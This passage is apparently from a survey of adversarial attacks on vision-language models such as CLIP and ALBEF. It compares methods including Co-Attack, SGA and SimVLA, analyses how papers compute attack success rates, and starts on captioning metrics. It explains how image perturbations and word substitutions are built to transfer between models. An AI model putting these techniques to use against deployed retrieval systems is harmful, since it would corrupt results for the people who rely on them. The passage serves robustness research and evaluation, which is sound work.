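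For universal attacks, it also matters which pictures the perturbation was fitted to. ETU's developers used test sets both to learn the perturbation and to score it. When both steps use the same dataset, the result shows that one pattern can disrupt many pictures, but not that it works on pictures outside that set. Their tests of a pattern learned on Flickr30K and scored on COCO are better evidence that it works on other pictures.

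Finally, an attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts, or targeted, where the model has to give a particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack on the beach photograph succeeds if any caption written for another picture comes first. A targeted attack might succeed only if "A man carries a surfboard" comes first. The attacker would then increase the photograph's similarity to that caption instead of only reducing its similarity to the right one. Targeted attacks are usually harder, since most changes that break the right match don't produce the chosen wrong one. The methods described below are all untargeted. Fang and colleagues' attack does pull pictures towards unrelated captions during training, but only to move them away from the right ones.

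### The methods, from separate attacks to SimVLA

The simplest baseline, Sep-Attack, applies two existing methods independently. Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters the image, and BERT-Attack replaces a word in the sentence with one predicted by a language model. The two changes can work against each other. In a visual entailment example from Zhang and colleagues, altering only the image changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but altering the image and sentence independently left the answer unchanged.

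Zhang and colleagues' own method, Co-Attack (2022), alters the text first and then chooses a change to the image based on the altered text, so that the two changes work together. They designed and tested it as a white-box attack.

Lu and colleagues designed the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA, 2023) to transfer between models. They noticed that Co-Attack pushes an image away from only one of its five captions, so the attack fails if another model still matches the altered image to one of the other four. This happened with 41 to 51 per cent of the Co-Attack images that had fooled ALBEF, depending on the target model. SGA pushes the image away from all its captions at once, at several image sizes, which reduced the figure to between 29 and 39 per cent.

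VLATTACK, from the same year, attacks fine-tuned models using their public pretrained versions. It disturbs the pretrained model's computations at every layer, because fine-tuning may change the final output substantially. It first alters only the image, then only the text, and alters both together if neither works.

The next two methods, as Ren and colleagues describe them, extend SGA. DRA, the Diverse Region Attack (2024), uses more versions of the image when choosing a replacement word: the original, an earlier altered version and the current one. SA-AET (2025) adds further versions sampled from those three. It also compares images and texts in a reduced embedding space, which is supposed to leave out features peculiar to the surrogate. Both methods aim to keep the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely, but they take longer to run. On the same task, SGA took 3,213 seconds, DRA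 6,238 and SA-AET 8,040.

SimVLA (July 2026), by Ren and colleagues, is a simpler method and took 2,873 seconds. It drops SGA's second round of text changes. It also chooses which word to replace by how much each word affects the caption's match with the picture, whereas earlier methods used the text alone. While altering the image, it ignores the caption word least related to the picture, such as "owner" in a caption about a dog playing under its owner's guidance when the owner is hardly visible. In Ren and colleagues' tests, SimVLA transferred better than SA-AET in nearly all comparisons, which suggests that much of the complexity added by the intervening methods was unnecessary.

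The two universal attacks, ETU and C-PGC, date from 2024. ETU learns a single pattern for images and leaves the text unchanged. During training, it also enlarges random pieces of the pattern and applies them to whole pictures, so that each region becomes disruptive by itself. An earlier universal attack, AdvCLIP, used a patch that could change the pixels it covered with no strict limit, which makes it easier to notice. C-PGC, by Fang and colleagues, changes the text as well, using one image pattern for all pictures and one replacement word for all captions. It trains a network to produce both by reversing CLIP's contrastive objective, so that matching pairs move apart and mismatched pairs move together.

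## What "attack success rate" counts

Attack studies usually summarize the comparison between clean and altered inputs in one number, the attack success rate (ASR). Studies compute it differently, so the same attack on the same model can have several success rates.

Three papers report different success rates for Co-Attack, the 2022 method that alters the caption and then the image. The figures all come from white-box tests on CLIP with a vision transformer (ViT) as its image encoder, using Flickr30K, R@1 and a budget of 2/255 for the image and one word for the caption. For text retrieval (TR), Zhang and colleagues, who designed the attack, report 73.80 per cent, Lu and colleagues 93.25 and Ren and colleagues 91.66. For image retrieval (IR), the figures are 58.14, 95.86 and 94.78 respectively.

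### Five measures

Suppose a test has $N$ queries, and the model answers $B$ of them correctly before the attack and $A$ after it. Let $L$ be the number of answers that go from right to wrong (lost), and $G$ the number that go from wrong to right (gained), so that $A=B-L+G$. Let $M$ be the number of queries for which the model gives a different answer after the attack, whether the new answer is right or wrong. In retrieval at R@1, the answer is the top result.

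For example, suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 queries right before an attack and 500 right after it. If 20 of those 500 were wrong before the attack, the model has kept 480 of its original right answers and lost 320.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score drop | $100\,(B-A)/N$, in points | 30 points |
| Relative drop | $(B-A)/B$ | 37.5% |
| Share of right answers lost | $L/B$ | 40% |
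| Error rate after the attack | $(N-A)/N$ | 50% |
| Share of answers changed | $M/N$ | unknown |

The score drop can never exceed the clean score, so a model that starts at 80 per cent can lose at most 80 points, and one that starts at 30 per cent can lose at most 30. The relative drop divides the score drop by the clean score, so its maximum is 100 per cent for every model.

Both measures subtract gains from losses. The share of right answers lost leaves out the gains, so in the example it is 2.5 percentage points (20/800) higher than the relative drop. An attack can produce right answers because, if it alters every caption in a gallery, it also alters wrong captions that used to outrank the right one, and some of them will fall below it.

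The error rate includes mistakes that the attack didn't cause. Of the 500 wrong answers after the attack, 320 are losses, and the other 180 are on queries the model also got wrong before. An alteration with no effect would still leave an error rate of 20 per cent, while the other four measures would all be zero.

The counts in the example give only a range for the share of answers changed. The 320 losses and 20 gains are all changes, so the share is at least 34 per cent. The 180 queries that were wrong both times may have kept the same wrong answer or got a new one. In IR, each caption has only one labelled image, so the share is between 34 and 52 per cent. In TR, it could be anywhere from 34 to 100 per cent, because the top result can also switch from one right caption to another. For entailment and grounding, Ren and colleagues use a criterion of this fifth kind, comparing the model's label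 or box with the one it gave for the clean input.

If the clean score is 100 per cent, the first four measures all give the same number. The choice of measure matters more when the clean score is lower, so it matters more for CLIP, which these studies use without fine-tuning and which is much weaker at retrieval than a fine-tuned ALBEF.

### Why the Co-Attack figures differ

In their table captions, Zhang and colleagues explain "attack success rate" only by saying that a larger value means a stronger attack, but the denominator can be worked out from their figures. In TR, the queries are Flickr30K's 1,000 test images, so a count of queries divided by the total is a multiple of 0.1 per cent. In IR, the queries are the 5,000 captions, so it is a multiple of 0.02 per cent. The table that compares Co-Attack with other methods contains 42 TR figures for Flickr30K, all multiples of 0.1, and 42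 IR figures, all multiples of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues must therefore have divided by the number of all queries, as in a score drop or an error rate, and not by the number of right answers.

Zhang and colleagues' figures for Co-Attack can't be error rates, because a query with a match in first place also has a match in the top ten, so an error rate can't rise as K grows. Their IR figures rise from 58.14 at R@1 to 75.52 at R@5 and 77.38 at R@10, and their TR figures go from 73.80 to 79.50 and then down to 74.90. Score drops can rise with K because the clean score also rises, which leaves more room for a drop. (Lost answers divided by all queries, $L/N$, would pass both tests too, but this differs from the score drop only by the gains.) In Lu and colleagues' supplement, by contrast, the rates for the same attack fall steadily, from 93.25 to 84.88 and 78.96 in TR and from 95.86 to 90.83 and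 87.36 in IR.

Converting a score drop into a relative drop requires the clean recall, which has to be inferred here. Ren and colleagues list 32 TR success rates at R@1 on Flickr30K with this CLIP as the target. Thirty of them equal a whole number divided by 815, rounded to two decimals as a percentage (91.66 per cent is 747/815). A random two-decimal percentage would do so about one time in twelve. In IR, 31 of the 32 rates fit a denominator of 3,104 in the same way. CLIP therefore probably answered 815 of the 1,000 image queries and 3,104 of the 5,000 caption queries correctly before the attack, which would make its clean R@1 81.5 per cent in TR and 62.08 per cent in IR. These values are plausible, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured 78.4 and 59.1 per cent with a smaller version of CLIP.

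The table below converts Zhang and colleagues' figures, assuming their copy of CLIP had the same clean recall. It includes three simpler attacks from the same papers: replacing only a word, altering only the image, and doing both independently (Sep-Attack).

| Attack on CLIP, R@1 | Zhang and colleagues, as printed | Divided by inferred clean recall | Ren and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
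| TR, text only | 19.60 | 24.0 | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| TR, image only | 56.20 | 69.0 | 69.57 | 70.92 |
| TR, Sep-Attack | 64.00 | 78.5 | 78.65 | 79.75 |
| TR, Co-Attack | 73.80 | 90.6 | 91.66 | 93.25 |
| IR, text only | 20.90 | 33.7 | 39.01 | 39.08 |
| IR, image only | 43.68 | 70.4 | 74.94 | 78.61 |
| IR, Sep-Attack | 51.08 | 82.3 | 84.50 | 86.79 |
| IR, Co-Attack | 58.14 | 93.7 | 94.78 | 95.86 |

For Co-Attack, the conversion reduces the gap between Zhang and colleagues' figures and Ren and colleagues' from 36.6 points to 1.1 in IR, and from 17.9 points to 1.1 in TR. The R@10 figures need little conversion. By the same reasoning, CLIP's clean TR recall at R@10 is 98.4 per cent, and the printed figures are already close, at 74.90 and 76.22. Dividing 74.90 by 0.984 gives 76.1.

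All the converted figures are still lower than those in the later papers. Gains, where CLIP goes from a wrong answer to a right one under attack, could explain part of this, because the conversion gives a relative drop, which can't exceed the share of right answers lost. For Co-Attack in TR, nine gains would close the gap with Ren and colleagues' figure. For the text-only attack, closing it would take 35 gains among the 185 images that CLIP had matched wrongly at first. That seems possible, since replacing one word in each caption changes the ranking but leaves much of it intact.

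Gains can't explain every difference between papers, though. Lu and colleagues' figures are mostly higher than Ren and colleagues', although both seem to use the same measure. For Co-Attack on ALBEF, their TR rates are 77.16 and 69.86 per cent respectively. Zhang and colleagues report 70.60, and the choice of measure changes that by only three points, given a clean recall of about 95.9 per cent (inferred in the same way). A difference of seven points must come from how each group ran the attack. Random variation between runs is probably too small, since the largest spread Lu and colleagues report for their own attack, SGA, is 0.99 points. One known difference is the size of the steps in which the attack changes the pixels. Zhang and colleagues give 1.25, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255, and Lu and colleagues give 0.5.

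### Comparisons that depend on the measure

Measuring an attack by score drop can also reverse the order of two results. For Co-Attack on CLIP, Zhang and colleagues' TR figure is lower on COCO (50.98) than on Flickr30K (73.80), while Ren and colleagues' figure is higher on COCO (97.86, against 91.66). COCO is harder for CLIP, so the model has fewer right answers to lose and its score drops less, even though the attack removes nearly all of them.

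The way success is counted also affects one of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions. They compared attacks on the separate embeddings of ALBEF and CLIP, found no clear difference in success rates, and concluded that the models' pretraining objectives have no significant effect on robustness. Their figures for Sep-Attack in TR on Flickr30K are almost equal, at 64.80 for ALBEF and 64.00 for CLIP, but ALBEF had more correct answers before the attack. Lu and colleagues' rates for the same attack are 65.69 per cent for ALBEF and 79.75 per cent for CLIP, so CLIP is clearly more fragile by this measure. This doesn't show that pretraining is the cause, because the ALBEF in Lu and colleagues' test also had the advantage of fine-tuning for retrieval.

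### How authors define the rate

Ren and colleagues give the clearest definition for retrieval, which is the share of the model's correct matches before the attack that drop out of the top K afterwards ($L/B$). In a transfer attack, these are the target model's correct matches. Their rates against CLIP, for example, fit a denominator of 815 whichever of four models served as the surrogate.

Lu and colleagues define the rate as "the percentage of attacks that only produce successful adversarial examples", which leaves open what makes an example successful. Each TR rate against CLIP in the table above is a whole number divided by 815 (93.25 per cent is 760/815), which leaves two possible definitions, the relative drop in recall and the share of right answers lost. The instructions that Lu and colleagues published with their code suggest the second definition. Each sample test command loads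 a folder of stored rankings through an option named "original_rank_index". Calculating a relative drop requires only the recall from the clean test, while a stored ranking for each query would help to check which right answers were lost in an attack. This is good evidence but not proof, since a script could load the rankings and still compute something else.

*MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025), which introduces an attack of that name, defines the rate as "the percentage of adversarial examples that successfully deceive the model". Its figures suggest that this excludes queries the model got wrong before the attack, although the wording could include them, which would make it an error rate. The TR rate for the text-only attack on CLIP is 28.34 per cent, which equals 231/815 and matches the other two papers to two decimals. An error rate would almost certainly have been higher, since CLIP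 gets 18.5 per cent of the queries wrong without any attack. *MAA* also gives a fourth pair of figures for Co-Attack on CLIP, 97.73 and 98.83 per cent. These are higher mainly because it uses an image budget of 4/255 instead of 2/255, and 40 steps instead of 10.

Fang and colleagues measure their universal attack, C-PGC, by the "performance deviations from the clean performance" it causes. That wording fits an absolute drop in score at least as well as a relative one. But some of their TR rates against CLIP on Flickr30K, such as 9.83 and 12.77 per cent, cannot be counts out of 1,000, so the divisor must be something other than the number of queries, probably the number of right answers. It is unclear whether Fang and colleagues subtracted gains.

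This kind of check works only if the clean score is below 100 per cent. In Fang and colleagues' R@10 results on Flickr30K, all the TR rates against ALBEF are multiples of 0.1, probably because ALBEF had a correct caption in its top ten for all 1,000 images before the attack. It therefore had as many correct answers as queries.

### What a paper has to report

A reader can work out the score drop, the relative drop and the error rate from the clean score and the score under attack. Working out the share of right answers lost also requires the number of gains. In the worked example, if a reader knew only that the score fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the share lost could be anywhere from 37.5 per cent (no gains) to 62.5 per cent (all 200 wrong answers became right).

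The reverse calculation has the same problem. If a model gets 80 per cent of 1,000 answers right and an attack makes it lose 40 per cent of those, 480 are still right. Up to 200 wrong answers could also become right, so the score under attack could be anywhere from 48 to 68 per cent. A success rate of 40 per cent, reported without a clean score or a definition, could mean a fall from 100 to 60 per cent, from 50 to 30 or from 45 to 5.

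Four counts avoid this: how many queries the model got right both times, how many went from right to wrong, how many went from wrong to right, and how many it got wrong both times. All four have to come from the same gallery, the same copy of the model and the same value of K, and TR and IR need separate counts. If the researchers attacked only the queries that the model had answered correctly, they need to report that, because such a test can't show wrong answers becoming right. To calculate the share of answers that changed, readers also need the model's answer to each query before and after the attack.

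Outside retrieval, papers often report the scores before and after the attack without calculating the difference. Lu and colleagues do this for captioning and grounding, as do Zhang, Bai and Huang. There is little alternative in captioning, because its metrics grade a sentence on a scale instead of marking it right or wrong. An absolute or relative drop in score still makes sense, but counting the right answers lost to an attack requires first choosing a pass mark.

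## Attacks measured on image-text retrieval

Most studies of attacks on vision-language pretrained models rely mainly on image-text retrieval. The same attack can have success rates of 97 per cent and 9 per cent in the same results table. The higher rate is usually measured on the model the researchers used to compute the attack, with only the top result counted, and the lower rate on a different model, with the top ten counted.

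### From the clean ranking to the altered one

On Flickr30K, the test starts with 1,000 images and 5,000 captions. The target model ranks all the captions for each image and all the images for each caption, and the researchers record which queries it gets right. They then run the attack on the surrogate to produce an altered version of every image and caption. The target model ranks these altered items in the same way, and a fused target such as ALBEF also recomputes its shortlist. The labels stay the same, so an altered caption still counts as correct for the photograph it was written for. The researchers then count the queries that the target got right before the attack but wrong after it.

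Images often have to be resized when they are transferred between models. Lu and colleagues shrink images computed on ALBEF or TCL to 224 × 224 pixels before giving them to CLIP, and enlarge images computed on CLIP to 384 × 384 for ALBEF and TCL. Shrinking blends about three original pixels into each new one, which probably cancels some of the attack's changes. Transfer from ALBEF to TCL needs no resizing because both models take 384 × 384 images.

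Papers rarely say in words whether they alter the whole gallery at once. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, which introduces an attack of that name, give a formula that settles it for their own definition. An attack on text retrieval succeeds if

$$t_i'\notin F_{TR}(v_i',D_t')_K$$

Here $v_i'$ is the altered image, $t_i'$ is its altered caption, and $F_{TR}(v_i',D_t')_K$ is the top $K$ results when the model searches $D_t'$, the set of all altered captions. (With five captions per image, all five have to be missing from the top $K$.) The formula for image retrieval likewise uses the set of all altered images. They say they follow SGA's settings, so the earlier studies probably worked the same way. The earlier results at least show that the galleries contained altered items, because attacks that change only captions have success rates well above zero in text retrieval, where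 the query is an unaltered image.

Altering the whole gallery doesn't always help the attack. In the earlier example, an attack that lowers the beach photograph's similarity with its own caption to 0.27 puts a wrong caption, "A person on the beach", first at 0.29. But if the attack also changes the wrong caption to "A person on the road" and its similarity falls to 0.22, the right caption stays first.

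Liu and colleagues argue that SGA and DRA have this weakness because they also lower the similarity of mismatched pairs. HQA-VLAttack therefore pulls each image towards the altered captions of other images in the same batch of 16 pairs. Those captions come from the test set, so the right caption has to compete with them, but an outside attacker would seldom know them.

The protocol as a whole assumes an attacker who can edit every picture and caption in a database and knows which belong together. Someone who only sends queries can do much less. In text retrieval (TR), an attack on images alters only the queries and an attack on captions alters only the gallery. In image retrieval (IR) it is the other way round. The supplement by Lu and colleagues has results for each kind of input separately. For SGA computed on ALBEF, the success rates at R@1 on Flickr30K, in per cent, are:

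| Task and target | Query altered | Gallery altered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR, TCL | 21.18 | 12.64 | 45.42 |
| IR, TCL | 26.43 | 28.00 | 55.25 |
| TR, CLIP-ViT | 10.92 | 27.24 | 33.38 |
| IR, CLIP-ViT | 36.82 | 16.72 | 44.16 |

CLIP-ViT is the version of CLIP with a vision transformer. An attacker who can only submit an image to it succeeds about one time in nine, a third of the rate papers usually report.

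### Five captions for one image

Lu and colleagues designed SGA because images altered by Co-Attack often still matched another of their captions on a second model. They found that after a Co-Attack, ALBEF ranked an image's worst-placed caption at about 2,400 out of 5,000 and its best-placed caption at about 600. Position 600 is far too low to count as a match, but another model ranks captions somewhat differently, and the best-placed caption has the fewest places to rise to return to the top.

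They then took the images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF, gave them to another model, and counted how many matched one of the captions that had not guided the attack. CLIP-CNN is the version of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer.

| Attack | Images that fooled ALBEF | of these, matched another caption on TCL | on CLIP-ViT | on CLIP-CNN |
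|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 74.60% | 46.78% | 41.69% | 41.82% |
| Co-Attack | 80.60% | 50.50% | 40.82% | 42.93% |
| SGA | 97.20% | 28.91% | 34.67% | 38.58% |

Lu and colleagues describe this as about half of all transfer failures. But the percentages are shares of all the images that fooled ALBEF, including some that also fooled the second model, so the shares of transfer failures would be higher. SGA reduces the problem a lot on TCL but only slightly on the two CLIP models.

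The use of several captions also accounts for only part of SGA's improvement. With one caption, SGA transfers from ALBEF to TCL in 40.04 per cent of cases in TR, compared with 15.21 per cent for Co-Attack. The rate rises to 45.52 per cent with two captions and 45.94 per cent with all five. It falls to 34.04 per cent without the resized copies of the image that SGA also uses, so these copies contribute about twelve points and the extra captions about six.

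### Eight attacks under one protocol

In July 2026, Ren and colleagues published a comparison of their own attack, SimVLA, with seven others. They ran all eight with an image budget of 2/255 and one replaced word per caption. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the success rates in TR on Flickr30K, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Alters | ALBEF (white-box), R@1 | TCL, R@1 | CLIP-ViT, R@1 | CLIP-ViT, R@10 |
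|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | image | 57.04 | 3.69 | 8.34 | 0.61 |
| BERT-Attack | text | 11.57 | 12.75 | 29.20 | 6.20 |
| Sep-Attack | both | 69.45 | 18.55 | 29.82 | 6.61 |
| Co-Attack | both | 69.86 | 18.65 | 29.57 | 6.20 |
| SGA | both | 96.98 | 45.84 | 32.39 | 8.64 |
| DRA | both | 96.30 | 48.16 | 36.69 | 8.84 |
| SA-AET | both | 97.08 | 54.69 | 37.81 | 10.96 |
| SimVLA | both | 94.79 | 63.65 | 52.52 | 17.58 |

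The four newest attacks all have white-box success rates close to the maximum, so white-box results no longer do much to show which is better. SimVLA has the lowest white-box rate of the four but the highest rate on every other model. TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF, yet it keeps more than a third of its right answers even under SimVLA. The results are in between on BLIP, which many transfer tables leave out, and where SimVLA computed on ALBEF succeeds 57.18 per cent of the time.

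The R@10 rates are much lower because ten wrong captions have to outrank all five right ones, whereas at R@1 one wrong caption is enough. Using the clean score inferred earlier, CLIP-ViT had a right caption in its top ten for 984 of the 1,000 images. SGA removed all the right captions from the top ten for 85 of them, and SimVLA for 173. A transfer attack on CLIP thus usually moves the right caption down by a few places. That matters to a program that uses only the first result, but much less to a person looking through a page of them. When the attacker has full access to the model, the effect is far larger, and SGA succeeds against ALBEF 91.90 per cent of the time at R@10.

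In IR, where only one image counts as correct for each caption, the R@10 rates on CLIP-ViT are higher, at 21.00 per cent for SGA and 33.32 per cent for SimVLA. Rates are also higher on COCO, which has a larger gallery. In TR at R@1 on CLIP-ViT, SGA reaches 58.11 per cent and SimVLA reaches 71.12 per cent.

### Why one word transfers better than the pixels

In text retrieval on CLIP-ViT, BERT-Attack succeeds 29.20 per cent of the time by replacing one word in each caption. SGA replaces a word and also alters the image, but its success rate is only three points higher. The difference is smaller in image retrieval, where BERT-Attack succeeds 43.20 per cent of the time and SGA 44.07 per cent. Lu and colleagues write that attacking both inputs always transfers better than attacking one. In their own text retrieval tests on CLIP-ViT, however, Co-Attack succeeded 23.60 per cent of the time by attacking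 both, while BERT-Attack succeeded 29.33 per cent of the time by attacking only the text.

Ren and colleagues' results for every pairing of surrogate and target help explain this. Each cell gives the TR success rate at R@1 on Flickr30K, first for BERT-Attack, which replaces one word, and then for PGD, which alters only the image.

| Surrogate | Target: ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
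| ALBEF | 11.57 / 57.04 | 12.75 / 3.69 | 29.20 / 8.34 | 32.57 / 9.96 |
| TCL | 11.89 / 7.82 | 14.54 / 81.98 | 29.57 / 7.24 | 33.46 / 10.34 |
| CLIP-ViT | 9.18 / 1.98 | 9.69 / 3.90 | 28.34 / 69.57 | 30.40 / 5.75 |
| CLIP-CNN | 9.38 / 1.98 | 11.70 / 3.79 | 27.12 / 0.74 | 30.40 / 84.16 |

The image attack is much more effective when the surrogate and the target are the same model, while the word attack is about equally effective either way. A word chosen with ALBEF does slightly more damage to CLIP-ViT than one chosen with CLIP-ViT. Tiny pixel changes exploit how one particular encoder responds to its input, and other encoders respond differently. Replacing a word removes information from the caption, which affects every model that relied on that word. If "surfboard" is replaced in "A man carries a surfboard", the right beach photograph is harder for any model or person to pick out.

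Another of Ren and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. They assumed a defender who knows which word the attack changed and either replaces it with a random string or deletes it. SGA's rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT fell from 32.39 per cent to 30.31 in one version and 27.85 in the other. The images were still altered, but altered images alone cause only about a third of that damage. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the absence of the original word, not from the choice of replacement. Whether the changed caption still describes the picture is a separate problem, and it affects how far these rates measure robustness.

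The choice of word still matters. When Ren and colleagues switched off SimVLA's method of choosing the word, which takes the picture into account, the rate on CLIP-ViT fell from 52.52 to 41.60 per cent. That drop is more than half of SimVLA's lead over SGA.

Lu and colleagues observed that attacks transfer better from fused to aligned models than in the opposite direction, but the table shows that most of this difference comes from the target models. With SimVLA, the rates are 48 to 57 per cent from ALBEF or TCL to the two CLIP models, and 22 to 26 per cent in the opposite direction. Replacing a word produces the same asymmetry, whichever model chose the word. The two CLIP models are easier to disrupt, at least in these tests, where they have not been fine-tuned for retrieval as ALBEF and TCL have. SGA adds about three points to the word attack in both directions, raising the rate from 29.20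 to 32.39 per cent for ALBEF to CLIP-ViT and from 9.18 to 12.41 per cent for CLIP-ViT to ALBEF.

Image changes transfer between models that are similar enough. When computed on ALBEF, SGA's image changes alone succeed against TCL 21.18 per cent of the time, compared with 4.64 per cent for Co-Attack's, so most of SGA's improvement over Co-Attack came from its image changes.

### Larger budgets

Ren and colleagues also ran SimVLA with a higher limit on one input and the standard limit on the other. The table shows TR success rates on Flickr30K in per cent, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

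| Words replaced | Image budget | CLIP-ViT, R@1 | CLIP-ViT, R@10 | TCL, R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/255 | 47.61 | 14.84 | 46.26 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 52.52 | 17.58 | 63.65 |
| 1 | 4/255 | 55.95 | 21.75 | 74.18 |
| 1 | 8/255 | 63.31 | 29.78 | 82.82 |
| 1 | 16/255 | 72.15 | 41.67 | 91.04 |
| 2 | 2/255 | 69.33 | 39.84 | 80.40 |
| 3 | 2/255 | 83.93 | 56.61 | 92.20 |
| 4 | 2/255 | 89.57 | 70.33 | 96.10 |
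| 5 | 2/255 | 93.87 | 78.35 | 98.21 |

On CLIP-ViT, replacing a second word has nearly the same effect as making the image budget eight times larger. On TCL, where pixel changes computed on ALBEF transfer better, the effect is about that of a fourfold increase. Replacing five words makes the attack succeed almost every time, but it also changes half of a ten-word caption. A model that still retrieved the original image would be ignoring what the caption says.

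A difference in perturbation budget can outweigh a difference between methods. SA-AET succeeds against CLIP-ViT 55.21 per cent of the time at 8/255, which is more often than SimVLA does at 2/255. A reader who took those two figures from separate papers would rank SA-AET first, but SimVLA leads by 15 points when both use 2/255 and by 8 points when both use 8/255. At 16/255 the gap almost disappears, with 71.25 per cent for SA-AET and 72.15 for SimVLA, so a gap measured at one shared budget may not hold at another.

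### Equal budgets, different papers

Two further attacks have the same budgets as SGA, 2/255 and one word, but differ from it in other ways. LSSA, from *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (Liu, Zhou and He, 2025), varies the image while computing the attack. At each step it makes 20 copies of the image, picks a block in each that is half as wide and half as high as the image, and shuffles the block's four quarters. Shuffling pieces of the entire image also improved transfer, but it reduced the white-box rate on ALBEF from 97.24 to 91.97 per cent, probably because retrieval depends on where things are in the image. Shuffling within one block kept the rate at 96.45 per cent. HQA-VLAttack pulls images towards wrong captions and also searches more widely than SGA for a replacement word. SGA picks a word and then tries ten substitutes for it. HQA-VLAttack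 tries replacing each word in the caption with every synonym that is close enough to it in a separate set of word embeddings, and keeps the replacement that lowers the similarity most.

The published TR rates at R@1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate, are:

| Attack | TCL | CLIP-ViT | SGA on CLIP-ViT in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSSA | 59.43 | 36.32 | 33.25 |
| HQA-VLAttack | 73.02 | 52.15 | 33.38 |
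| SimVLA | 63.65 | 52.52 | 32.39 |

The three papers' results for SGA agree to within a point, which suggests that they ran similar tests. They also seem to use the same measure. The description of the success rate in *HQA-VLAttack* reads like an error rate, but when CLIP-ViT is the target of a transfer attack, the paper's TR figures are whole numbers divided by 815, which is apparently the number of queries that CLIP-ViT got right before the attack.

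Small differences in set-up could explain SimVLA's 4-point lead over LSSA on TCL, but not its 16-point lead on CLIP-ViT. The method used to strengthen the image change step by step can by itself make a 4-point difference. When SimVLA uses ordinary PGD, its rate on TCL falls from 63.65 to 59.43 per cent, which happens to be exactly LSSA's figure.

Neither SimVLA nor HQA-VLAttack is better overall in the published figures. HQA-VLAttack has the higher TR rate in seven of the twelve transfers between the four models, by as much as 18.5 points from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, and SimVLA has the higher rate in the other five. SimVLA ranked first of eight attacks in Ren and colleagues' comparison, which did not include HQA-VLAttack. HQA-VLAttack also uses wrong captions from the gallery, an advantage that the budgets don't account for. Measuring how much this contributes would require running the attack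 with wrong captions from elsewhere.

### How precise the rates are

Flickr30K's test images are a sample of the photographs the test could have used, and another 1,000 would give somewhat different rates. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent queries, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. The interval is widest when $p$ is 50 per cent. With 1,000 TR queries it is then ±3.1 points, and with 5,000 IR queries ±1.4. If the rate is a share of the right answers lost, $n$ is the number of right answers. For CLIP-ViT, the inferred counts of 815 and 3,104 give ±3.4 and ±1.8 points.

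The IR figures are too optimistic, because the queries are not independent. Five captions share one image, and if an attack moves that image far enough away, all five queries fail together. With $m$ captions per image and an average correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the captions of an image always succeeded or failed together ($\rho=1$), 5,000 queries would carry no more information than 1,000, and the interval would again be ±3.1 points. With an example correlation of 0.3, it would be ±2.1 points. Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling. They draw 1,000 images at random with replacement, take all five captions of each, recompute the rate, and repeat this many times to see how much the rate varies. Ren and colleagues correctly note that their TR results fluctuate more than their IR results because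 there are fewer queries, but the difference is probably smaller than the number of captions suggests.

SimVLA's lead of 20 points over SGA on CLIP-ViT is far outside this uncertainty. The gap between DRA and SA-AET on the same target is 1.1 points, or about nine images, and could easily be due to chance. So could SimVLA's lead of 0.9 points over SA-AET at 16/255.

When two attacks are tested on the same images, the difference between their success rates can be estimated more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because images that are easy or hard for both attacks cancel out. The precision depends on the number of images on which only one attack succeeds. If DRA and SA-AET had 100 such images out of 815, the interval for the difference would be about ±2.4 points, compared with ±4.7 for two independent samples. This count can't be calculated from the success rates alone, so papers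 would have to publish it or the result for each query.

Results can also vary between runs. In the checklist accompanying *HQA-VLAttack*, Liu and colleagues say they give no error bars because they use one fixed random seed, their results are stable, and earlier studies rarely gave any. Repeating a run with the same seed can't show how much the results would change with another seed. Even if the results were stable across seeds, they could still differ on photographs other than the 1,000 used.

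## Image captioning: datasets and scores against human captions

A photograph has many good captions, and no dataset can list them all. Researchers therefore collect a few human-written reference captions for each image and measure how closely a model's caption resembles them.

Most captioning scores come from COCO, which has five captions per picture. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) lists the instructions for the crowd workers who wrote them. The workers had to describe the important parts of the scene, leave out minor details and proper names, and write at least eight words. These instructions produced captions that are uniform in style and about ten words long, such as "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building". Papers usually report results on the test images of the Karpathy split.

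### How a model writes a sentence

At each step, a captioning model's decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the image $I$ and the words so far. The probability of a whole caption is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T\mid I)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid I,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

After "a woman throws a", for example, the model might give "ball" a probability of 60 per cent and "frisbee" 15 per cent. The simplest method picks the most probable word each time and stops when the model produces an end marker. Beam search keeps several partial sentences and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Either way, each word depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake near the beginning can change the rest of the sentence.

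Early captioning models chose each word from a fixed list. *Image Captioning with Object Detection and Localization* (2017) used a list of 10,020 words and replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times in COCO with a single marker for unknown words. Such a model can't name an object if the word for it isn't on the list.

### Scoring two captions by hand

Take two references for the beach photograph:

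- "a woman throws a ball for a dog on the beach"
- "a woman in a red coat plays with her dog by the sea"

The candidate caption "the lady is playing fetch with her pet near the water" is right but shares few words with the human reference captions. The other candidate, "a woman throws a ball for a horse on the beach", copies the first reference except for one wrong noun, "horse".

BLEU-4, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of a candidate's runs of one, two, three and four words (n-grams) also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so the two uses of "the" in the reworded caption count as one match. If $p_n$ is the share of n-grams of length $n$ that match, then

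$$\text{BLEU-4}=b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad b=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-l_S/l_C}\right)$$

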